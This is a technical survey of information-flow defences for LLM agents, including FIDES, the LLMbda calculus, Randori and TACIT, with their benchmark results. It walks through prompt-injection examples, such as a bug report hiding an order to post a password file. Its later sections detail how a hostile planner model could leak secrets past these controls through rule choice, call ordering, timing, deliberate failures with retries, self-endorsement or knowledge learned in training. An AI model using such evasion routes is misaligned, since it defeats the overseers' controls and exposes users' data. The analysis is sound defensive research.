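The *trusted-action* rule is for consequential calls, such as transferring money or deleting a file. It requires that the planner decided on the call in a context of trusted data only:

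π_f = (T, ∅)

The empty set of readers is the strictest level of confidentiality, so this limit accepts data at any level and checks only integrity. An operator can set the same limit for important arguments, such as the recipient of a payment.

The *permitted-flow* rule is for calls that send data out. If a call sends data d to an audience S, the rule sets

π_d = (U, S)

This accepts data of any integrity, but everyone in S must be among the permitted readers of d.

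The permitted-flow rule doesn't prevent prompt injection. Text planted in an e-mail could still make the agent send a message, but only to people who are allowed to read its contents. With the trusted-action rule alone, the agent can send confidential data to anyone if it decided to do so before any untrusted data entered the conversation. Costa and colleagues reason that such a release can be assumed to be intentional. Security researchers call this *robust declassification*, where declassification means deliberately lowering a confidentiality label so that data can be released. However, a hostile model could intend such a release itself.

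The published tests of FIDES relied heavily on the trusted-action rule. Of the 27 tools with a policy, 21 needed only a trusted context, including the tools for sharing a file and posting a web page. Another five, such as the one for sending e-mail, could run if the call met either rule. The confidentiality check was compulsory only for the tool that adds participants to a calendar event, which had to satisfy both rules.

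The tests also used a stricter version of the permitted-flow rule, which rejected any message containing an untrusted link, because web requests can carry data to an outsider. Microsoft similarly recommends treating displayed links as public channels unless they lead to an approved site.

### Variables and the quarantined model

Under the basic scheme, an agent that reads one e-mail from a stranger can't take any consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing the e-mail's text in a *variable* and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, and the surrounding code replaces it with the text just before the tool runs. The text keeps its own label, and the conversation's label doesn't change.

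FIDES hides a field from the planner only if the field's label would make the conversation's label stricter, so the planner may still see an e-mail's date but not its body.

Many tasks require a model to read the hidden text. In 2023, the developer Simon Willison proposed the *Dual LLM* (large language model) *pattern*, which uses two models for this. The planner, which has tools, doesn't see untrusted text. A *quarantined model* without tools reads it instead. In FIDES, the planner sends the quarantined model a question and the names of some variables. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels on the conversation and on all the variables used. An injected instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't act on it.

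The planner can also *inspect* a variable, which brings its contents into the conversation along with their label. According to Kolluri and colleagues, this makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, another system based on the Dual LLM pattern, because CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) instead lets the model that reads untrusted data keep its tools, because the labels restrict which ones it can use afterwards.

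### An example with three e-mails

Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise three new e-mails and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. Priya wrote the first e-mail to Alex and Dana, Marco wrote the second to the same two people, and a supplier wrote the third to Alex alone. The agent treats all e-mail text as untrusted, so the labels are

(U, {Priya, Alex, Dana}), (U, {Marco, Alex, Dana}) and (U, {supplier, Alex})

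and their join is (U, {Alex}). Alex's request is trusted and contains no secrets, so the conversation starts at (T, everyone).

Without variables, all three e-mails enter the conversation, which now has the label (U, {Alex}). The model writes a summary and proposes a call to send it to Dana. The call, the recipient's name and the summary all get the same label. The call fails the trusted-action rule because its context is untrusted, and it fails the permitted-flow rule because Dana isn't in {Alex}. The policy engine blocks the call. It would do so even if the summary left out the supplier's e-mail, because the model has already read that e-mail.

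With variables, the planner sees only three names, and the conversation stays at (T, everyone). The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary, which goes into a new variable with the label (U, {Alex}), and then proposes sending that variable to Dana. The labels are now different for each part of the call:

call: (T, everyone)

recipient: (T, everyone)

summary: (U, {Alex})

The call passes the trusted-action rule unless the operator also requires the message text to be trusted. In the published tests, a message had to pass only one of the two rules, so Dana would get the summary. An instruction hidden in the supplier's e-mail could distort the summary, but it couldn't redirect the message, because the planner chose the recipient without seeing the e-mail.

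The summary still fails the permitted-flow rule, since hiding the text from the planner doesn't give Dana permission to read it. But with variables, the planner can ask for a summary of only Priya's and Marco's e-mails, which gets the label (U, {Alex, Dana}) and may go to Dana under either rule. Without variables, this would be impossible once the agent had read all three.

### Answers of limited size

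Sometimes the planner needs to learn something from the hidden text before it can choose its next step. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner only needs to know whether there is a request, so it can ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and read that. If the answer is yes, the planner can have the quarantined model put the meeting's details into a variable and pass them to the calendar without reading them.

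FIDES enforces the form of the answer through *constrained decoding*, which prevents a model from producing output that doesn't fit a specified format. It then adds the answer's type μ to the label, which becomes (ℓ, μ). The types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. An operator can therefore write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes-or-no answer in a consequential action but rejects untrusted free text. The same method could allow the release of a single bit about a secret.

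The type describes only one answer, and joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits without any change in type, so an operator who wants to limit the total has to count the questions separately. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their main evaluation because most of the test tasks didn't need it, so their results provide little evidence of how well typed labels work in practice.

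### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of everyday tasks and prompt injection attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues used an attack that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools, and paired each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment. Most of the 2025 results are from GPT-4o and some are from o1, an early reasoning model. Both models are now well out of date.

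Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected and rejected them. In some such cases, the benchmark had counted an attack as successful because the agent requested a tool call that the policy engine then blocked.

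Two choices in the evaluation make FIDES's result of zero successful attacks less impressive. The researchers assigned integrity labels by marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This was a reasonable way to test the enforcement, but it didn't show whether a company would label its own data correctly. They also didn't count attacks that only altered the agent's text, such as by making it recommend a particular hotel, because FIDES isn't meant to stop those.

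FIDES's main advantage over a basic planner with the same checks is that it completes more tasks, with an average improvement of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Kolluri and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with GPT-4o and three newer models, counting the tasks that the agent finished without asking a human for approval.

| Year | Model | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
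|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 2025 | o1 | 44.4% | 60.8% |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% |
| 2026 | o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| 2026 | o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% |
| 2026 | GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% |

The 2025 figures average the four environments equally, while the 2026 figures are shares of all tasks, so small differences between the two years don't mean much. FIDES led every comparison by 8 to 16 points. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policies, and it reached 72.7% with GPT-5.

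Costa and colleagues compared the planners with the checks turned off to measure how much the variables alone reduce task completion. FIDES completed 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic planner with o1, and 23.7 points fewer with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. The gap is larger when FIDES runs with the checks on. With o1, it completed about 61% of tasks, compared with about 84% for a basic planner without checks. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimate that the GPT-4o fees for FIDES were 1.6 to 4.3 times those for a basic planner with checks, depending on the environment.

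Some of the failures are deliberate. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is hard to distinguish from an injection attack, so the policy engine blocks most banking actions once the agent has read the file. Occasionally the agent completed a task that the researchers expected the policy to block. In one case, the user wanted a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner judged a large payment suspicious from its amount, without reading the untrusted description, so its context was still trusted and the policy engine allowed the password change. The labels track what information influenced the decision, but they can't be used to check whether the decision was a good one.

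AgentDojo's attacks are now so easy to resist that they don't separate good defences from bad ones. In the tests that *Language-Based Agent Control* reports, every model resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack environment, even without policy enforcement. Resisting a fixed list of known attacks is much easier than resisting an attacker who adapts, so these results don't justify dropping the checks. Kolluri and colleagues cite work in which attackers got past more than a dozen defences that relied on training, prompting or filters. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, injected text diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and website, but never diverted PRUDENTIA.

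### FIDES in Microsoft's agent framework

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. An attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so adds a "private" label to its context. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the policy engine blocks the post or, if the developer prefers, asks a human.

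This policy is stricter than most in the AgentDojo tests because the confidentiality limit applies even in a trusted context. The tool would reject the comment even if the model had tried to post the passwords without being prompted to.

By default, the framework puts untrusted tool results into variables and uses a quarantined model to process them. With these settings, it doesn't hide results that are private but trusted, so the main model reads the password file directly. FIDES's algorithm can also hide secrets from the planner, but the AgentDojo tests created variables only for untrusted data.

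A developer also has to add the labels. The framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer connects a customer database and forgets to label it, the framework treats the customers' records as data anyone may read. Microsoft is considering a default that would treat unlabelled results as untrusted, but that change alone wouldn't make them confidential.

Another limitation is that one untrusted item affects the rest of the run unless someone removes it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that verifying an item's origin, for example by a digital signature on a tool's documentation, could justify a less restrictive label, provided that a policy authorises each exception.

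### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which is a weaker property than noninterference. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the agent's stored data that differ only in their secrets. An uncleared observer can't tell them apart, which we can write as d₁ ≈ d₂. Now run the agent on d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such d₁ and d₂,

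g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

An observer must see the same result when the same steps are applied to different secrets. A step that copies a private file onto a public page violates this requirement, because a different file would have produced a different page.

Under noninterference, the agent can choose new steps for d₂, whereas under explicit secrecy it repeats the steps from the first run. Explicit secrecy therefore does not cover what the observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps. Denning's two-line program fails noninterference but satisfies explicit secrecy. When a is 7, the program's only action is to set b to 1, which has the same effect whatever a is. Similarly, an agent might read confidential sales figures and then visit a public website only if sales had risen. The request would contain nothing about sales, but someone who could see the visit and knew what it meant would learn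 one bit.

The formal definition of explicit secrecy also counts the arguments of each tool call as part of the fixed steps. If the model reads a secret and writes it into a message, the message is therefore treated as unchanged when the secret changes, so this doesn't count as a leak under the definition. The protection in this case comes from the label check in the loop.

Costa and colleagues exclude implicit flows, such as information in the order of tool calls, and place side channels such as timing and the length of network packets outside their model. They considered requiring noninterference but judged it too restrictive, because once a tool had read secret data, the agent could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on smartphones, make the same compromise. The compromise is sensible against prompt injection,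 where an outsider has to manipulate the planner through text that FIDES can hide. But a hostile planner chooses the order of the tool calls itself and could encode information in it.

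## Which guarantees hold when the model is hostile

FIDES's results against prompt injection depend on the model being honest, and only some of its protection holds if the model isn't. The table compares FIDES with other systems. FLOWSEAL controls the release of labelled data, TACIT runs model-written code only if it passes a type check, and KAIROS confines the agent with a separate layer. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents.

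| System | Assumption about the model |
|---|---|
| FIDES | Trusted, and contains no secrets of its own |
| PRUDENTIA | Trusted, even to decide when untrusted data should count as trusted |
| FLOWSEAL | Trusted |
| TACIT | Not trusted |
| KAIROS (confinement layer) | Not trusted |
| LLMbda calculus | May respond in any way, but contains no secrets of its own |

### Integrity rules

The trusted-action rule treats any decision made in a wholly trusted context as what the user intended. But a model with its own aims may make decisions the user didn't intend, even in such a context.

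Suppose the finance agent reads the company's sales figures, which have the label (T, {finance}), and proposes a call that would send them to a competitor. The agent has read nothing from outside, so the call also has the label (T, {finance}). The trusted-action rule checks only integrity, so the policy engine allows the call without the model having to trick it or look for a flaw in it.

Writing the guarantee as a comparison of two runs makes the problem clearer. Let A(M, t, u) be the consequential actions of an agent that uses the model M and receives trusted data t and untrusted data u. An integrity rule aims to ensure that, for all u₁ and u₂,

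A(M, t, u₁) = A(M, t, u₂)

The same model, M, appears on both sides of the equation. If M sends the figures to the competitor in every run, the untrusted data makes no difference and the equation holds. Integrity rules restrict outsiders' influence on the model, so they don't stop a hostile model that leaks data without that influence.

This affects 26 of the 27 tools with a policy in FIDES's published tests. For those tools, a planner that kept its context trusted faced no confidentiality limit.

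A policy that accepts either rule is only as strong as the trusted-action rule, because a hostile planner can choose which one to satisfy. FIDES's variables make the trusted-action rule easier to satisfy. In the earlier example, the planner sent Dana a summary that only Alex was cleared to read, and the call passed because the planner had never seen the e-mails behind it. A hostile planner could have named any other recipient. Hiding the text protects an honest planner from injected instructions, but it also keeps a hostile planner's context trusted while it decides where the text goes. Requiring both rules closes this gap, although only the permitted-flow rule then contains the model.

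An obvious repair, treating the model itself as an untrusted source, would block every consequential call. Everything the model writes and every call it proposes would get the integrity label U, which never satisfies the trusted-action rule's limit of T. In the AgentDojo tests, this would disable 22 of the 27 tools, including those for sharing files and posting web pages. The remaining five could run only when the permitted-flow rule allowed it.

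To get the other tools back, someone has to *endorse* the model's decision, which means marking it as trusted. A human or a fixed program that the model can't influence could do this, but the model can't credibly do it for itself. According to *APPA* (2026), PRUDENTIA shows the planner the labels and policies and lets it choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a human for approval. This is a reasonable way to spare users needless questions when the planner is honest, but a hostile planner would endorse any data useful to it. *APPA* instead has the reference monitor work out how to proceed, using prerequisites and permissions that developers registered in advance.

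### Why the permitted-flow rule is stronger

The permitted-flow rule relies on a label that code outside the model computes by joining the labels of everything in the context. If nothing in the context is more secret than {finance}, then no function of the context is more secret either, so the label is correct even if the model is hostile.

This guarantee depends on the join being conservative, meaning that it includes the label of every input the model has read. That is inconvenient for an honest agent, which often ignores most of what it reads, but it is the only safe assumption for a hostile one because nobody outside the model knows which inputs it used.

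The rule still has gaps. Some come from how FIDES applies it, and others from information that never had a label.

#### The decision to make a call

The permitted-flow rule limits the data being sent but not the decision to send it. This makes no difference in the basic planner, because the message gets the same label as the conversation. When the planner uses variables, however, an argument can have a less strict label than the decision to use it.

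Suppose the planner reads a confidential forecast and then sends a journalist one of several public press releases, each stored in its own variable. The rule allows the call because the press release is public. But the planner chose it after reading the forecast, and a journalist who knew what the choice meant would learn something about the forecast, which makes this an implicit flow. FIDES has already labeled the call {finance}, but the rule doesn't compare that label with the audience.

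A stricter rule would check everything together. If ℓ_f is the label of the call, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments and S is the audience, the rule would require

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊑ (U, S)

*SPA* works in much this way. Its planner writes a complete plan, and a verifier goes through it in order, keeping a *program-counter label* for the current position, as Fenton's Data Mark Machine did. This label starts as the label of the user's query. At each step, the verifier joins it with the labels of all the values the step uses, and rejects the step if the combined label is too strict for the destination. FIDES already computes the call's label, so it would need a change of policy to do the same, but no new tracking.

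After reading the forecast, the planner couldn't send the journalist anything, not even a press release it would have sent anyway. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference because of this kind of restriction. Even with this restriction, an observer might learn something from whether and when the agent finishes its work.

#### What explicit secrecy requires of the model

Explicit secrecy, the formal property that Costa and colleagues use for FIDES, assumes only that the model is deterministic, so that the same conversation always produces the same response. It doesn't require the model to be honest. Deployed models usually pick their words partly at random, but this is a minor obstacle because one could treat the random numbers as another input.

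A more serious limitation is that explicit secrecy doesn't count it as a leak when the model types a secret into an argument. An agent with no label checks could read the sales figures, retype them in a public post, and still satisfy explicit secrecy.

A mandatory permitted-flow rule does block that post, so the mechanism is stronger than the property proved about it. The proof does not cover the simplest attack by a hostile planner, so the case for using FIDES against one depends instead on the argument about conservative joins.

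#### Knowledge that never had a label

Taint tracking starts when a tool returns labelled data, so it doesn't cover information the model learned in training. If a company has trained a model on its internal documents, the model may be able to reproduce parts of them at the start of a task, when its context is still public. Both of FIDES's rules would let that text through.

FIDES avoids the issue by assuming that the model is public as well as trusted. Without that assumption, the label of a response y to a conversation h should include the label of the model's weights θ:

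L(y) = L(h) ⊔ L(θ)

Here L(θ) is the join of the labels of all the training data. One confidential document in that data would make everything the model writes confidential, even a meeting invitation. This labeling is correct but nearly useless for an agent that has to write to suppliers. The practical alternative is to keep confidential data out of the training of any model that can communicate externally, and to let a model trained on such data write only to people cleared for it.

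A model that helps with an AI company's research may learn during training about unpublished methods or the safeguards around it, and the company can't later label that knowledge separately from everything else the model learned. It is uncertain how much of this a model could deliberately recall, but a hostile one would have a reason to try.

Instructions can cause a similar gap. Costa and colleagues label the system message and the user's request as trusted and public by default. If a user pastes unreleased figures into a request, or a developer puts a password in the system message, that label allows a hostile planner to send them to anyone. This is much easier to fix than knowledge in the weights, because the operator only has to change the default label.

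### Dropping the labels of irrelevant inputs

Conservative joins often block harmless messages, so several researchers have tried to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. Some of their methods make the model answer again without the inputs it supposedly didn't need, and others don't. Against a hostile model, the label is reliable only if the model has to answer again.

#### Answering again without the secret

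Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, search for the least strict label that still supports a good answer. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads the full context C, whose documents have the combined label L, and writes an answer y.
2. For a less strict label L′, the system keeps only the documents with labels at most as strict as L′. Call this smaller context C′. The system then measures how well the model could have predicted y from C′.
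3. If the loss is small enough, L′ becomes a candidate. The system picks one of the candidates and has the model answer again using only C′.
4. The system discards y and returns the new answer y′ with the label L′.

To measure the loss, they use *perplexity*, which is higher the more surprising a model finds a text. If U is the negative of the perplexity and λ is the loss that the operator will tolerate, L′ is a candidate when

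U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ

A hostile model can distort this test because it supplies the probabilities. It might make an answer that depends heavily on a secret look predictable without the secret. But the system discards that answer, and the model writes a new one without the secret in its context. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that mistakes in the test therefore can't make the returned label too permissive. They were considering misleading documents, but the argument also applies to a misleading model.

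One weakness is that the system chooses L′ after examining the model's response to the full context, so the choice itself may depend on the secret. With only the labels "public" and "secret", the choice can reveal at most one bit per answer. In one experiment, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. An observer who could tell which combination the system chose could learn up to 14 bits from the choice.

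An operator can avoid this by fixing the label in advance. If a message is going to Dana, the system can give the model only the documents that Dana is allowed to read, without first trying the full context. The system then has nothing to estimate, though the answer may be worse if the missing documents mattered.

The experiments also show why the second answer is necessary. On questions about pairs of news articles, the method wrongly dropped a label in 19% to 23% of the cases where it relaxed one, even when the search for relevant articles worked perfectly. With a realistic search, the figure was 26% to 30%. If the system had kept the original answer and only changed its label, those labels would have been wrong even if the model was not hostile.

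Siddiqui and colleagues also tried asking the model which documents it had used. In the experiment with 14 documents, the smaller of two Llama 2 models identified the right combinations for 1.6% of questions and the larger one for 12.7%, compared with 86% for the main method. Those models are old and newer ones would probably do better, but a hostile model's account of its sources couldn't be trusted however capable the model was.

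#### Estimating influence without a second answer

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) leaves the original answer in place and measures how strongly each part of the prompt affected it (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026). It makes small changes to the numbers that represent a piece of text inside the model and observes how much the probabilities of the next word change. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent recommends hiring the applicant. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

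For a piece of text T and changes of size τ, the score is

GIF = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ)

where each λᵢ measures how strongly the output reacts to changes in one direction. Štorek and colleagues proved, with a computer-checked proof, that this score bounds the true flow of information I from small random changes to the model's next output:

I ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The theorem assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the given prompt, and it covers only small changes to that prompt.

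What a hostile model leaks depends on what it would have written if the secret had been different, which can involve a much larger change than the small ones the score reflects. Suppose a model's message depends on whether a confidential sales figure is above a threshold. If the figure is well above it, a small change to the figure doesn't affect the message, so the score can be close to zero. The message still reveals one bit, because a figure below the threshold would have led to a different message. The proof is correct, but it doesn't bound this kind of leak.

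GIF was also better at finding prompt injections than confidentiality violations. Its score is how often it ranked a run with a violation above one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six models, it scored between 0.75 and 0.91 for injections on AgentDojo, depending on how many of the most influential pieces of text were counted. For privacy leaks on AgentDAM, it scored between 0.64 and 0.75. RTBAS, an older method based on the model's internal attention weights, scored only 0.54 to 0.57 on the same leaks. The evaluation identified the private text for both methods, and the models weren't trying to hide what they had used.

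An agent may have a good reason to use private data, so finding an influential piece of text isn't enough to decide whether to block the message. In a second set of tests, Štorek and colleagues gave the most influential passages to another language model, which decided whether to allow the action. This worked about as well as showing that model the entire record, and on the longer benchmarks it used roughly a third as many tokens. But the safeguard depends on a model's judgement about a message that a hostile model may have written to look innocent.

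GIF needs access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. Štorek and colleagues found that a small substitute model can take the measurements instead. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters analysed the work of one 200 times larger, it gave almost the same results as the original. A hostile large model can't tamper with the internals of the small one, but the small one only shows how it would itself have reacted to the secret. If the large model has its own way of expressing what it read, there is no reason to expect the substitute to share it.

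Other tools reconstruct the path of information after the agent has finished, by searching the record of the run for similar meanings and likely causes. They can help an investigator, but they can't stop a message that has already been sent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a middle way, using labels that estimate how much information about each input an output contains. A hostile model could still try to defeat these estimates.

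The only safe use of estimates is to choose what to leave out of the context before the model answers again. A bad estimate then makes the answer worse or reveals a little through the choice of documents, but the model writes the final message without the secret text in its context.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference that covers the content of the model's messages as well as its choice of actions. Every agent written in their language has this property, including agents that run code the model wrote. They also used a computer to prove that the program that calls the model follows the theorem's rules, so the proof covers that program and not only a simplified design.

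In the LLMbda calculus, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. When the model replies with code, that code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. So if the model has read a secret, everything its code computes is labeled at least as secret. The proof makes no assumption about what the model writes or how the system turns the reply into code.

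To keep such an agent useful, the language lets a program copy a conversation, work in the copy and then discard it. The agent can have the model read a secret in the copy while the main conversation stays public, and the answer keeps its strict label. The language also blocks writes to the public conversation from any branch that depends on a secret, because whether a new message appeared there would reveal information about the secret.

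#### What the theorem guarantees

An observer may see data up to some level m, and two starting situations differ only in secrets above that level. The model's responses are partly random, so each situation can lead to different results. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees the result q in the first and second situations. Over all q, each set of probabilities can add up to less than one, because some runs never finish, and a run that the policy blocks counts as unfinished.

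Ordinary noninterference would require μ₀ = μ₁. The theorem is *termination-insensitive*, which means that it allows the secret to affect whether a run finishes. It guarantees that there is a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most one, such that for every result q

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q)

For example, a program that always publishes "up" if sales rose and "down" if they fell violates this condition, because ω would have to assign both words a probability of one, which adds up to two. A program that publishes "done" if sales rose and otherwise never finishes satisfies the condition, because ω can assign "done" a probability of one, but someone who waits for "done" and never sees it still learns that sales didn't rise.

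Garby and colleagues also bound the size of this effect. If d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that a run doesn't finish in each situation, then

½ Σ_q |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2

If every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero, and each possible observation has the same probability whatever the secret is. In the "done" example, d₀ is 0 and d₁ is 1, so both sides equal one half.

A hostile model can fail on purpose, for instance by proposing a call that it knows the policy will block, so d₀ and d₁ are partly under its control. A single failure reveals little, but a system that automatically restarts failed runs may let the model send another bit each time. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, whose retry loop sits outside the code that tracks labels. They also found that CaMeL's tracker misses the kind of implicit flow in Denning's two-line program, where information leaks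 because an instruction doesn't run.

The agent Randori first tests its code on artificial data, where a failure can't depend on a real secret. It corrects any mistakes there and only then runs the code on real data. An operator who expects a hostile model would also need to limit how often anyone can restart the real run.

#### What it means for a hostile model

The theorem does not assume that the model is honest. Garby and colleagues conclude that even "a fully compromised model's plan" must comply with the policies of the tools it uses, provided that it doesn't endorse any data. This guarantee suits a hostile planner much better than explicit secrecy does.

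However, a hostile model can comply with a policy and still leak secrets. In one of the paper's examples, the e-mail tool follows the trusted-action rule: it checks that a message's subject and body are trusted but accepts secret content. A hostile model could use this tool to send secrets to an outsider. The theorem would still hold because the message keeps its secret label inside the program, but the recipient could read the e-mail regardless of its label. To contain a hostile model, whoever writes the tools has to label every source correctly and make every outgoing tool check that the label permits everyone who will receive the data.

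Randori lets the model write endorsements into its own code before it has seen any outside data. An endorsement can turn an untrusted payment instruction into a trusted one, so the integrity labels offer little protection against a hostile model. Confidentiality still holds, because a second theorem shows that no endorsement can make the program reveal secrets to an observer who isn't cleared for them. Allowing the model to lower confidentiality labels in the same way would remove that protection.

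The published tests concern prompt injection. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. These results make it more plausible that people could use such an agent, but the tests didn't examine whether Randori contains a model that is trying to leak data.

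The proof compares two runs of the same model and assumes that the model's responses depend only on the conversation. Both conditions limit what the theorem guarantees about containment. If the model learned a secret in training and publishes it in every run, the two runs look alike and the theorem holds even though the secret has leaked. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that receives information in some other way, such as through a cache it shares with other users.

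The proof also treats tools and data sources as parts of the program and compares only the final results. A real agent sends e-mails while it is working, and nobody can recall them if the run later fails. If the agent would normally send n public messages, the point at which it stops can carry up to log₂(n + 1) bits. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include interaction with outside tools and data. Until someone extends the proof in that way, an operator can hold all outgoing messages until the run has finished and discard them if it fails.

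## Systems designed for a hostile model

TACIT and KAIROS, both published in 2026, assume that an agent's model may be working for an attacker. TACIT lets the model plan work on secret data without reading it. KAIROS lets the agent read whatever its task requires and checks everything that leaves the machine.

### Capabilities and capture checking in TACIT

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). They assume the planner, a model running in someone else's cloud, may behave in any way, including cooperating fully with an attacker. They also distrust every program it writes and everything it reads from outside. The trusted computing base consists of the compiler for the Scala programming language, a library of tools, the software that runs the checked programs, and an optional language model on the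 user's own computer.

The planner can't call tools directly. It writes short Scala programs, and the compiler checks each one before it runs. A *capability* is a value in a program that gives permission to do something, such as write to a particular file or contact a particular website. Programs can't forge capabilities, so they can affect the outside world only through the ones they receive.

*Capture checking* makes the compiler track these permissions through types, which compilers already use to distinguish, say, text from numbers. The type of a function also lists the capabilities that the function can use. `String ->{f} String` is the type of a function that turns text into text and can use the file `f`, while a function of type `String -> String` can't use any capability. Such a function is *pure*, meaning it can compute a result but can't print, send or change anything outside itself.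 *Local purity* is the ability to require this of one part of a program while the rest has normal access to files and the network.

Secret values arrive in a container named `Classified`, which the planner's programs can't open. They can only pass a function to the container's `map` method, which applies the function to the secret and puts the result in a new container. The method accepts only pure functions. For example, the compiler accepts this program, which removes surrounding spaces and capitalises the text:

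```
secret.map(s => s.trim.toUpperCase)
```

It rejects this one, because printing requires a capability and the planner would see the printed text:

```
secret.map(s => { println(s); s })
```

The same rule stops implicit flows. If the secret in Denning's two-line program is in a container, the program can compare it with zero only inside `map`, where changing the public variable would be a forbidden side effect. Odersky and colleagues conclude that pure functions guarantee noninterference, although the guarantee doesn't cover running time.

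Capabilities also expire. A program that asks for access to a folder gets a capability that works only within one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep it for later.

Ordinary Scala has features that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler, so TACIT bans those features in the planner's programs. The core of capture checking has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted language as a whole needs a further argument. Library code can also bypass the restrictions if a programmer marks it as safe, and the guarantee then depends on that programmer being right.

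*Language-Based Agent Control* takes a similar approach in Haskell, applying the same policies to the model's programs and the developer's code. Garby and colleagues suggest that type checks of this kind would complement the labels that their LLMbda calculus tracks while a program runs.

### Comparing contracts without reading them

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a set of confidential contracts and summarise what has changed. The planner can use a document database, a comparison tool, an output file, and a quarantined model that writes summaries and has no memory. It writes a program with four steps:

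1. Fetch the contracts, which arrive in containers, and combine the containers.
2. Run the comparison tool on matching documents inside the container.
3. Pass the differences to the summarising model, whose answer stays in a container.
4. Write the summary to the output file, which the user can open.

The planner has organised all the work without seeing any of the contracts' text. Nobody has to review its program for leaks, because the compiler rejects any program that would send that text elsewhere.

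TACIT also shows the user and the planner different output. If the program prints the summary's container, the user's terminal shows the text, while the planner receives only `Classified(****)`. If the user asks how long the summary is, the planner can write a program to calculate the length but does not receive the answer.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, also hides text from the planner, storing it in variables, but the planner can choose to inspect them. TACIT's planner cannot look inside a container because it lacks the capability that opens one.

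Hiding a secret from the planner isn't enough if the planner can still decide where the secret goes. *SlotGuard* (2026) replaces private values such as passwords and file paths with placeholders before a transcript goes to the model's provider, and restores the real values on the user's side when the model replies. *PlanTwin* (2026) gives a cloud planner a sanitised stand-in for local data. Both are sensible ways to protect a user's privacy from the provider. But if a hostile planner put a placeholder in a message to an outsider, the user's computer would fill in the secret unless something else checked the destination. TACIT prevents this because a program can't use the contents of a container in a side effect, such as sending a message.

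### Exceptions, running time and the local model

As in the LLMbda calculus, a program's failure may reveal something about a secret. TACIT can't ban failures, since any program might divide by zero or run out of memory. Instead, it catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which can go into containers like any other secret. In the version that Odersky and colleagues built for AgentDojo, the planner receives neither the error message nor any sign that a function inside a container failed. This is inconvenient when the planner is honest, because it can't detect the failure and the user may receive an empty answer.

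TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through running time. A function may take longer on some secrets than on others, and the planner can notice the delay. A function that never finishes for some secrets also leaks information, and the type check doesn't rule it out. If the planner can distinguish only two outcomes, each call leaks at most one bit, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 256 calls, but the type system doesn't limit the number of calls. Ryoan closed this kind of channel by fixing the processing time in advance, and TACIT would need a similar control outside the compiler.

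If the planner's program starts an external tool such as git, the compiler also can't check what that tool does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

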